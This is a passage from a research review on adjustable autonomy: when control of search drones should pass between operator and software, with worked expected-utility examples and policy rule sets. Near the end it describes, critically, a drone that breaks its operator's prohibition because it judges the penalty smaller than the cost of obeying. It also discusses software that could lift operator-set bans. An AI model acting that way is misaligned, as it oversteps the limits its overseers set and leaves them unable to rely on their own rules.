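The operator needs to judge whether drone 4 can handle the higher level of automation. Its planner may work well over open moorland but badly among cliffs, or its lanes may cross drone 3's new route. An operator who is short of time is likely to give the command without checking, because drone 4 keeps flying either way. After a downward switch, the operator can easily see that the job is unfinished because the drone is waiting for instructions, but after a poor upward switch, the operator may see nothing wrong until drone 4 has searched the wrong slope for several minutes.

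The operator still has work to do after switching a task to full automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which a fully automated task became an extra monitoring task for the operator, and people are relatively poor at monitoring for long periods.

A higher level of automation can also make it harder to switch back down later. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011) reviews a series of experiments in which automatic path planning helped people detect targets and place them on a map. However, the timing data suggested that people had a slightly poorer sense of where the robots were. An operator who has to take drone 4 back would need that knowledge and would have to spend time recovering it.

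### How often to ask the operator

When the operator keeps the right to approve plans, each new plan is another interruption, and software can produce plans far faster than a person can assess them. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes a planner that needed less than a second to plan ten tasks for four vehicles. Human guidance still improved the team's performance by up to 50%, though it brought no significant improvement on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

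In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) used the same simulation to test how often the planner should prompt the operator to consider a new plan. The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could accept, reject or try to change the plan, and could also replan without a prompt. Rapid replanning kept them busier and led to worse overall performance.

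People who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them and replanned on their own schedule. But the participants chose how to respond, and those with video-game experience tended to follow the prompts more, so part of the difference may reflect skill. Participants also had trouble trusting the planner. In a thesis that builds on this experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) reports that about 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. Some could not tell what it was doing, and one complained that its priorities did not match their own.

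In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then let operators set the interval between prompts themselves. Each of 29 people completed three 15-minute sessions. Sixteen of them had used the simulation in an earlier experiment. The sessions started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or up to 30, 20 or seven prompts per session if the operator didn't change the setting. Operators could use a dial to choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

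Operators used the dial in 62% of sessions, but its starting value influenced the settings they chose. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and about 93 when it started at 120. They found and tracked the fewest targets in sessions that started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started at 45.

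The share of time operators were busy no longer differed between the three starting points, whereas it had clearly differed between fixed intervals in the earlier experiment. Clare and colleagues conclude that people could use the dial to moderate their own workload. The dial did not improve overall performance, and they note that deciding on an interval may take attention in ways that aren't obvious. The intervals people chose also did not correlate with performance. The starting value clearly mattered, but the results don't establish that 45 seconds is the best setting throughout a mission.

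That figure would be a poor guide for drone 3 in any case. When an operator ignored a prompt in these experiments, the vehicles kept following the last approved plan and could still exchange tasks. Drone 3's last approved plan leads into a closed gorge, so ignoring a prompt about it would have much worse consequences. The operator could reasonably turn off routine prompts about small improvements to the search and still want to hear about drone 3 immediately.

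### Relying on advice under time pressure

An operator with 15 seconds to compare routes can save most of that time by accepting whatever the drone suggests. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) describe two errors that people can make when they treat automated advice as infallible. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system has not detected it. Drone 3's operator would make this error by overlooking strong wind on the ridge because no warning appeared. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as the operator would by accepting the valley despite knowing about the jacket.

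In several experiments, people relied more on automated advice when they were short of time. Participants in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, and this improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller in 2009. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more often and performed as well as the aid or better.

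Accepting every suggestion from a drone helps a hurried operator only if the drone is right more often than the operator. If the operator picks the right route 70% of the time and the drone's suggestion is right 90% of the time, accepting every suggestion raises the success rate to 90%. If the suggestion is right only 60% of the time, accepting every suggestion lowers the success rate to 60%.

In a less encouraging study, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people inspect luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had a less reliable one. According to Salatino and colleagues, time pressure worsened performance both with and without an aid, and people accepted many incorrect recommendations.

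In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly reduced accuracy. People became worse at both rejecting wrong AI advice and adopting right advice, so haste seems to have made it harder to tell good advice from bad. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to greater reliance on the AI, but that alone would not explain why people became worse at adopting right advice.

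*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared how 28 people used AI advice on pathology images with and without time pressure. With time pressure, an index of how strongly the advice influenced their answers rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The increase was statistically significant but modest, and a larger influence is harmful only if the advice is wrong.

It is harder to tell whether people in a hurry check advice less, because these results mostly concern their final answers. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives indirect evidence: people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice. They chose how long to take, so the difficulty of a case could have affected both their speed and their answer. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first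 decision, but their use of the advice and their accuracy got worse.

None of these experiments on advice had people supervise several robots, so they leave out the time it takes to find a robot and remember what it was doing. They also measure how reliable advice is on average, which may be a poor guide to a single urgent decision. Drone 3's software could choose well on nearly every flight and still be wrong about the valley, because it lacks information about the jacket. The operator knows about the jacket, but needs enough time to remember it before accepting the suggestion.

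## When should control change hands before a deadline?

Drone 3 can hover for 60 seconds before it must commit to a route. The operator knows about the jacket beside the ridge path and would probably choose better than the drone, but may not answer in time. The drone could choose at once, wait for the operator for as long as the battery allows, or wait for a while and then choose. The best option depends on how much better the operator's choice would be, how soon the operator is likely to answer, and how much harm each second of delay does.

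### Fixed time limits in an office

An office system for scheduling meetings produced a useful model of this problem. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, which their research group at the University of Southern California used daily. Each member had a software agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. If the user seemed likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday could ask the user what to do or decide by itself.

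In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers when to ask. Once it asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided if the user didn't answer within five minutes.

This helped, but it led to new failures in daily use. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else or include the option of one longer delay.

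The five-minute limit also suited some requests much better than others. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If answers arrive at a constant rate, five minutes is long enough for 63% of requests at a desk but only 8% of those on a handheld. When no answer came in time, Friday had to decide, regardless of its uncertainty or the harm a mistake could do.

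### The value of asking

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which plan in advance who holds a decision, in what order and for how long, and what happens if no answer comes. They write each strategy as a string, with H for the human and A for the agent. H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if the human hasn't done so by then. A alone means the agent decides at once, and H alone leaves the decision with the human indefinitely.

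In Miller's terms, a drone with full authority follows A, and one that needs approval follows H. A drone that acts after an agreed delay unless the operator overrides it follows something like H(T)A, where T is the delay.

Comparing strategies requires four quantities:

- h(t), the expected value of the human's decision at time t, including the cost of possible mistakes
- a(t), the same value for the agent's decision
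- p(t), the probability density of the human answering at time t
- W(t), the wait cost, meaning what the team has lost by time t because nobody has decided

The wait cost can only rise until the deadline. After that it stays the same, because the delay has already done all its harm. The expected utility of each strategy is the value of the decision minus the wait cost, averaged over the times at which an answer might come:

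EU(A) = a(0) − W(0)

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) × [h(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T p(t) × [h(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [a(T) − W(T)]

The last formula has one term for when the human answers in time and one for when the agent takes over at T.

### A worked example

The following numbers for drone 3 are illustrative and do not come from Scerri and colleagues. The operator's decision is worth 10, the drone's is worth 6, and each second of waiting subtracts 0.2. Response times are exponentially distributed, so if the operator hasn't answered yet, the chance of an answer in the next second is the same however long the drone has waited.

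| Average response time | Wait cost per second | Drone acts at once | Drone asks, then acts after 20 seconds | Drone asks and waits without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.2 | 6 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 30 seconds | 0.2 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The drone should ask an operator who usually answers in five seconds, but not one who usually takes 30. The slower operator would still make a better choice than the drone, but the expected penalty for waiting is greater than the benefit. If the penalty is 1 per second, the drone should not ask even the faster operator.

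A simple rule explains all three rows. Suppose the operator still hasn't answered and the drone is considering waiting one more second. The probability of an answer in that second is roughly the response rate, which is 1 divided by the average response time. An answer would improve the decision by the quality gap, here 10 − 6 = 4. The drone should therefore wait as long as:

response rate × quality gap > wait cost per second

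The same rule follows from the formula. With constant values, the derivative of EU(H(T)A) with respect to T is e^(−rT) × (rg − w), where r is the response rate, g the quality gap and w the utility lost per second of waiting. Waiting longer helps only if rg is greater than w. For the five-second operator, rg is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so waiting helps when w is 0.2 but not when it is 1. For the 30-second operator, rg is only 0.13, so waiting helps in neither case. When w is 0.2, the break-even response time is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 seconds.

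The sign of this derivative does not depend on T, so if asking is worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile after a minute without a response. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that if the response rate is constant and the wait cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back. A time limit therefore makes sense only if something changes during the wait.

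The estimate of how soon the operator will respond can change during the wait. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be free, with an average response time of five seconds, or busy with drone 1, with an average of 60 seconds. The longer the operator stays silent, the more likely it is that they are busy. After about eight seconds, the expected response rate falls below the break-even rate of 0.05 a second, and drone 3 should choose for itself. Waiting up to about eight seconds before acting is worth 6.7 on average, compared with 6 for acting at once and 3.5 for waiting without limit.

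The second-by-second rule can also make a drone give up too early. Operators need time to understand a problem, so they almost never give a good answer in the first few seconds. If an answer never comes in the first 10 seconds and then takes another five on average, asking is worth 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, which is still better than 6. But a drone that applied the rule in the first second would act immediately. When the response rate rises during the wait, the drone has to compare whole strategies, as the formulas do.

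### Buying time

An agent can sometimes postpone the deadline. Friday could delay a meeting, and drone 3 might land on a ledge to save its battery. Scerri and colleagues call such an action D. It has an immediate cost c, and it sets the clock for the wait cost back by an amount b. If the agent takes the action at time d, the total cost at a later time t is:

C(t) = W(d) + [W(t − b) − W(d − b)] + c

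The strategy of asking, buying time, asking again and finally acting then has this expected utility:

EU(HDHA) = ∫₀^d p(t) × [h(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫_d^T p(t) × [h(t) − C(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [a(T) − C(T)]

Buying time helps only if the cost per second of waiting would otherwise rise. If that cost is constant, C(t) equals the ordinary wait cost plus c, so the team incurs the extra cost of the delay, c, without any benefit.

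Suppose drone 3 loses 0.2 in value for each second it hovers during the first 40 seconds, and 1 a second after that because its battery reserve is running low. The operator takes 10 seconds on average to answer. If no answer has come by 40 seconds, the drone should choose for itself, because the response rate times the quality gap is 0.4, which is less than the 1 a second it would lose by hovering. From that point on, its choice is worth 6. If landing lowers the value by 1 but lets the drone wait another 30 seconds at the lower rate, the expected value rises to 6.9.

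Landing would not be worthwhile if the operator takes a minute on average to respond, because an answer would probably still come too late, or if the operator takes a second, because the drone could wait for the answer without landing. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where gaining time was most valuable at intermediate response rates.

A Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, selected the strategies used in the office. It calculated the best action in each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting, taking into account where the user was and how often the meeting had already been moved. It ruled out a fourth delay.

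They estimated that asking and then acting was worth 41.9 for a small meeting when the user was in the office, while acting alone was worth 14.8. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both were worth 14.6, so asking brought no benefit. Waiting indefinitely had a large negative value in every case, because they assumed that the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting grows exponentially.

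Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. This is a before-and-after comparison within the group that built the system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new strategies. The researchers also had months of experience with the same few types of decision, which someone operating robots in a search may not have.

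In further tests of the model on random teams of three to 25 decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there, but it usually did better to ask briefly and then act if waiting did a lot of harm.

### Handing over as the deadline gets closer

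Some deadlines leave almost no time to ask the operator. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analysed an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, but above that speed should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, understand the situation, decide, and start braking if necessary. The alarm may also be false, or a burst tyre or bird strike may have caused similar symptoms.

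Inagaki calculated the expected loss from wrong and late decisions and found that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

A clearer display could help the pilot keep authority for longer. The pilot has to interpret an "engine failure" message, because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. A display could show "go" or "abort" instead. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with a transfer of authority.

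Drone 3 has more time, but the same principle applies. In the earlier timeline, the operator needed 30 seconds to understand the situation and choose a route. An operator who first looks at drone 3 with 10 seconds left cannot make a considered choice. The drone could therefore take over the decision shortly before the deadline, unless the operator is already working on it. If the operator knows about this arrangement before take-off, the handover will not surprise them.

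*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a similar form of shared switching. The operator normally sets the level of automation, and the machine changes it only in special circumstances, such as a hard time limit. The operator therefore has control when there is time to use it, and the machine can still switch levels when the operator is too busy to do so.

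### Warning the operator or acting

A machine that detects a problem can warn the person or deal with it directly. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two for cars. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer must detect both the danger and the driver's failure to react. If these detections fail independently of each other, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

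P(prevented by warning) = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds to warning)

P(prevented by acting) = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction)

Automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning the driver because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 98% of failures to react, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Warnings would then prevent 65% of accidents, and automatic braking would prevent 93%.

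False alarms are equally likely either way, because both systems use the same sensors and the same test. The probability is:

P(false alarm) = P(detects danger when there is none) × P(detects inaction)

A driver can ignore a needless warning, though, whereas a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

The better choice therefore depends on how common real danger is. Suppose a computer monitors 1,000 situations in which the driver isn't braking. Ten are dangerous, and the computer wrongly detects danger in 2% of the safe ones. Braking automatically would prevent about 9.3 accidents, and warning the driver would prevent about 6.5. Either way, there would be about 20 false alarms. Automatic braking is the better choice only if an accident is at least seven times as bad as the extra harm of braking needlessly instead of giving a needless warning.

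The computer can reduce false alarms by collecting more information before it assesses the situation. A system that brakes by itself can wait longer than one that warns the driver, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, the driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or block the lane change. Blocking prevents the most accidents. But if the computer is wrong, blocking also prevents a safe lane change, whereas the driver can still push through a stiff wheel.

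Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai had earlier tested these systems in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might accept both kinds of intervention less readily on a real road.

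Warnings to robot operators also depend on a human response, and that dependence probably matters more than it does in driving. A driver is usually watching one road, but an operator with four drones may be looking at another drone when the warning comes. If operators responded in time to only 30% of warnings, the warnings would prevent 28% of accidents.

Other parts of the analysis are harder to apply to drone 3. A car can easily detect whether the driver is braking, but the drone cannot tell whether a silent operator has missed its request or decided to wait for the cloud to lift. Braking is also nearly always right when the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, whereas the drone must choose between two routes and may choose the wrong one even after detecting the problem correctly. If it chose correctly only 60% of the time, acting would succeed in 56% of cases. A warning that 70% of operators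 answered in time would succeed in 65%, provided they chose correctly. So acting is not always better than warning, even leaving aside who would be responsible for a mistake.

The simulator results suggest that the operator would mind less if drone 3 flew through the valley after an unanswered request than if it refused an order to fly over the ridge. Like the stiff steering wheel, the drone could give a warning, in this case of strong wind, and still carry out the order once the operator confirms it.

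### Which robot should get the operator's attention?

A strategy that works well for each drone separately may work badly for the team when two drones need help at once, because both compete for the same operator. Scerri and colleagues recognised that sending a user many decisions at once makes the user less likely to answer any of them promptly, but left the problem to future work.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that each work through their own tasks and may get stuck on any of them. Calculating the best allocation of the operator's help becomes impractical for large teams, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of robots. The paper's method instead gives each robot a score called a Whittle index, which is roughly how much helping that robot now is worth, and the operator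 helps the robot with the highest score. In simulations, this method came close to the best possible result and outperformed other methods that work for large teams.

However, scoring each robot separately cannot always produce the best order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this for software agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. In the paper's example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If the team adds task C, which only the person can resolve, B should come first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, and the person will then be free for C.

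No score based on A and B alone can account for this reversal. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the penalty added when each pair of tasks shares one person. If neither agent can find its own answer and both have run out of other work, this added penalty is the lower of the two tasks' delay penalties per period, multiplied by the average number of periods until the person is available. For example, suppose the delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2.

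On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most important task. In separate simulations, its advantage over a policy that ignored how tasks compete for the person was 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. With four drones, a simple score for each one may therefore be good enough, although these simulations did not include a deadline like drone 3's, after which an answer is useless.

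Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask for help earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. Drone 3 could send its question when it first detects cloud ahead, then go on searching its current lane. If the cloud lifts, it can withdraw the question. Judging drones only by how rarely they ask for help would discourage these early requests.

Two other methods deal with practical limits on who can help. In *FlyKites* (2025), each request has a priority and a minimum duration, and the operator can help only if a chain of robots maintains a radio link for that long. A drone in a gorge may have no such link, and would then have to decide alone unless another drone left its search to act as a relay. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) applies to teams with several operators. It sends each failure to the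 person best able to fix it, while balancing the workload between people beside the robot and people working remotely.

There is still little evidence about how well people follow these allocations with real robots. Dahiya and colleagues used simulations, and Wang and colleagues replaced the person with a script that always answered correctly. The alarm experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose efficiency when software chooses the next robot for them, which could cancel out the benefit of attending to the robots in a better order.

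### Estimating the numbers during a mission

All these methods need estimates of how soon the operator will answer and how much the answer will help. In the worked example, a drone that expects a five-second operator but has a 30-second one does 1 point worse by asking with a 20-second limit than by acting at once, and 2 points worse by asking without a limit. A drone that makes the opposite mistake never asks the fast operator and loses about 3 points. If the five-second estimate is correct, the limit lowers the score by less than 0.1 points. The limit is therefore worth having in case the estimate is wrong, even though it has no benefit in the model with known, constant values.

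When Wang and colleagues tested their method with wrong estimates, its average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, but the worst single case was 10.26% above it. The simpler policy that ignored competition between tasks did better when they underestimated how often the person was available. Scerri and colleagues found that small changes in their settings hardly affected Friday's behaviour near the values they used, but had large effects elsewhere. For example, Friday asked in far fewer situations once the expected response time passed a certain point.

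Past response times may also be misleading when several drones need help. An operator who usually takes five seconds to answer one drone cannot answer four in that time. Hussein and Abbass describe models of the operator as a server working through a queue, with service times that depend on workload. Such a model could update the expected response time as requests accumulate.

The system would still have to detect whether the operator had noticed the request, since unnoticed requests caused the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. A "seen" button could help. Once the operator pressed it, drone 3 could reasonably wait longer. If the operator didn't press it within a few seconds, the drone could repeat the alert or prepare to act. But pressing the button would take some of the operator's time.

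Decision quality is harder to estimate. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated explorations of tunnel-like environments to train a robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions while checking its photographs of objects. One session had no alerts, one had alerts triggered by fixed rules (for example, if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds), and one had alerts from the trained system.

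With the trained system, the robot explored 678 square metres on average, compared with 596 under the fixed rules and 569 without alerts. The trained system sent fewer alerts per session than the fixed rules (10.7 against 17), and more of them led to useful help (63% against 47%). Participants also reported the lowest workload with the trained system. Recovery time fell from 14 seconds to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

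This is good evidence that a robot can estimate the value of help during a task, at least when it can measure that value within seconds. Jiang and colleagues judged help by how much new ground the robot covered afterwards. Drone 3 would not get quick feedback from this measure, because both routes cover new ground and only one may lead to the walker. Their system did not predict response times, and their simulation assumed people answered immediately. They tested one robot at a time and left competition between several robots to future work.

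The worked example also assumes the operator's answer is worth 10 whenever it arrives. If a hurried operator just accepts the drone's suggestion, the answer is worth only 6, and the drone has lost time waiting without getting a better decision.

A robot also cannot fully assess the value of information it doesn't have. If drone 3's software has no information about the jacket, it may rate its own choice of the valley at 9.5 instead of 6. It would then calculate a quality gap of only 0.5, and the drone would leave without asking the operator, even one who answers in five seconds. Scerri and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by letting users override the calculation, for example by forbidding Friday from deciding alone in the five minutes before a meeting. Once drone 3's operator heard about the jacket, they could forbid the drone from choosing a route without asking, but they would still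 need to specify what it should do if the battery ran low before an answer came.

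## What rules let operator and robot share responsibility?

A rule that forbids drone 3 to choose a route without asking must also specify what the drone does if the operator doesn't answer. Any switch in the level of automation raises the same problem. The operator and the drone must follow the same rules about who makes the decision now, who may change that, and what silence means. Otherwise, the operator may expect the drone to choose a route while the drone waits for instructions, or the drone may set off while the operator assumes it is still waiting for an answer.

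### What joint work requires

People who work together settle most questions of shared responsibility without discussing them. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) examines what a machine would need in order to do the same. It lists four requirements for joint work: an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, the ability to redirect one another, and common ground.

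They call the agreement a Basic Compact. This often unspoken agreement commits each party to the shared goal even when a private one would be easier. It also obliges anyone who is about to drop out to tell the others. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to show other drivers that the usual expectations no longer hold. In the search, drone 3 should report that its planner has failed. The operator has the same duty. An operator about to spend a minute flying drone 1 by hand is, in effect, dropping out of the work with the other three drones, which can plan better with that information.

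Predictability matters because nobody can plan their own part without some idea of what the others will do. Members of experienced teams can predict each other because they have worked together for years. Organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead, and a rescue service whose operators change from one search to the next probably has to do the same.

Redirecting one another means being able to change what another party is doing as conditions change. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions the parties share, including knowledge of what the others have noticed. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he phoned to check. Drone 3 similarly cannot detect whether a silent operator has noticed something. The jacket beside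 the ridge path is a gap in common ground in the other direction, because the operator knows about it but the drone's software has no information about it.

If ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing, until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. The crew then take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch. The usual remedy is a warning at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that fixed thresholds tend to trigger too early or too late because they ignore the situation. A drone compensating for wind should report that it is nearing its limit, and how near it should be before reporting depends on what else the operator is doing.

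All this signalling takes time and effort, and limiting both is one of the ten challenges in the title. A protocol that requires the operator to confirm every message could use up the time it was meant to save.

The paper bases its argument on studies of human coordination and does not test a design. It concluded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such a compact, though restricted versions might be possible. The systems below use restricted versions, which replace unspoken understanding with explicit rules that software can check.

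### Can, may and must

KAoS is a software framework for regulating robots and other programs through policies. Van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, describe a policy as an enforceable constraint on what a given actor does in a given situation. Authorizations and obligations each have a positive and a negative form:

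| Policy | Effect | Example for drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | It may fly over the ridge |
| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | It may not enter drone 4's sector |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | It must tell the operator when its route is blocked |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | It need not report each turn over open moorland |

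A negative obligation is easy to confuse with a ban. A drone that need not report its turns is still free to report them.

These policies don't determine what the drone is able to do, so its permissions may not match its abilities. The worst mismatch is an obligation that nobody can meet, such as a duty to report by radio from inside a gorge with no signal. A designer who lists what each party can, may and must do will see such a mismatch before the flight.

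KAoS keeps its policies outside the robot's own program, so nobody has to rewrite the robot's code to change them. Suppose a designer wants robots to beep before they move, to alert people nearby. The designer writes that policy by choosing words from menus, and the system sends it to a program called a guard on each robot. When the robot is about to move, the guard checks which policies apply and makes the robot beep. Anyone who uses the system can read and edit the policy. If two policies conflict, the one with the higher priority wins.

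A guard can keep a drone hovering, but it can't make a person answer a request. Any rule that depends on the operator therefore also needs a provision for when the operator doesn't comply.

Fixed policies can also be wrong for a particular situation, so the framework included a component called Kaa, short for KAoS adjustable autonomy. Bradshaw, Jung and Kulkarni (2005) describe how Kaa works out what changes, if any, to make to a machine's autonomy in a given context. It uses influence diagrams, which set out the available decisions, the uncertain events that affect them and the value of each outcome, so that software can calculate which decision has the best expected result. The researchers demonstrated Kaa in work for the US Navy on clearing mines with robots.

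For drone 3, such a component could compare keeping the ban on drone 4's sector with lifting it for five minutes. This resembles the earlier calculation of whether to wait for the operator, but the result is a change in the rules rather than a single action, so it needs its own limits. If software can lift any ban whenever it calculates a benefit, the operator can no longer rely on any ban. Under a sensible limit, Kaa could widen a drone's permissions for a short time, with notice, but could never remove the operator's right to name a route.

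### Rules for a whole team

Some duties belong to a team rather than to any one member. Nobody can say before take-off which drone should deal with an injured walker, because that depends on where the walker is and which drones still have battery. Van Diggelen and colleagues call such a duty a collective obligation, and their policies turn it into individual tasks once something triggers it.

If the team has a leader, the leader takes on the obligation personally, and anyone who sees the trigger must tell the leader. The leader may then make a plan and ask members to carry out parts of it. If there is no leader, the first member able to meet the obligation takes the role. A central directory accepts only one registration, so two members can't both take charge. A member who sees the trigger but can't deal with it must tell the whole team. An obligation counts as met if anyone completes the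 action before its deadline.

They ran these policies on a simulated Mars mission in which an astronaut, Benny, has a spacesuit failure and a colleague, Brenda, sees it. In the most centralised version, Brenda reports to Herman, the leader. Herman asks a rover to fetch Benny, waits until it reports back, asks for surgery, waits again, and then asks for nursing. In the version with the most freedom, Brenda alerts all six others, and Anne takes the lead. Anne gives the team all three requests at once, along with the order to carry them out in, and members volunteer.

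The centralised version makes it easier to find who was responsible when something goes wrong. But it fails if Herman is out of reach, and every report has to go to him and an answer has to come back before anyone acts. The radio delay between Earth and Mars is therefore a serious objection to leaving decisions on Mars with controllers on Earth. Drone 3's operator is much closer, but an operator who is busy for 40 seconds also delays the response.

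The simulation shows little more than that the rules run as intended. The astronauts were programs that always did what the policies required. The researchers left failed plans and replanning to future work, so the rules described in the paper would not have sent another rover if the first had broken down on the way to Benny.

Daniela Dybalova's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (2017), uses norms to set how much freedom each member of a mixed team of people and software agents has in a given situation. A norm here is an obligation or prohibition with a numerical priority and a sanction for breaking it. A norm for a group can split into norms for its members, or for smaller groups within it. The same norms apply to people and software agents, and the agents weigh them and decide whether to comply.

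Suppose drone 3 is prohibited from choosing a route without approval (priority 6) and obliged to leave the hover before its battery reaches the reserve (priority 9). If it can't satisfy both rules, it can break the prohibition and accept the sanction, which is probably what the operator would want. But a drone that weighs sanctions may also break a rule because it estimates that the sanction is smaller than the loss from obeying. If it estimates that waiting will lose 3 points and the sanction is 2, it leaves. Its estimate doesn't include the jacket, so the drone would break the rule in exactly the case the operator made it for. Enforcement through a guard seems safer for the few rules that must hold, and sanctions are better suited to the rest.

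Dybalova tested the framework in Colored Trails, a computer game built for research on how people and software agents make decisions together. The experiments, run with mixed teams of both, confirmed that norms could coordinate the teams and vary their members' freedom with the context. Because real people took part, this is stronger evidence than van Diggelen and colleagues could offer. But results from a game can't establish whether a rescue operator would tolerate a drone that broke a rule for what it judged to be a good reason.

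### A rule set for the blocked drone

The following example rules are built from the KAoS policy types. Times count from when drone 3 stops at the gorge, where it can hover for 60 seconds.

| Situation | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Planned route is open | The drone may choose its own path inside its sector | Positive authorization |
| Any time | The drone may not enter another sector without the operator's approval | Negative authorization |
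| Route is blocked | The drone must hover and send a request with its options, its deadline and what it will do if nobody answers | Positive obligation |
| Request has arrived | The operator must accept or refuse by second 20 | Positive obligation |
| Operator is flying another drone by hand | The operator need not answer | Negative obligation |
| Operator has accepted | The drone may not choose a route before second 50 | Negative authorization |
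| Operator has refused, or a time limit has passed | The drone may fly the route it announced, even through another sector | Positive authorization, with priority over the ban on other sectors |
| Drone is about to leave | It must repeat the route to the operator and warn any drone whose sector it will enter | Positive obligation |
| Second 60 | The drone must have left the hover | Positive obligation |
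| Drone is past the blockage | It must announce that it is choosing its own path again | Positive obligation |

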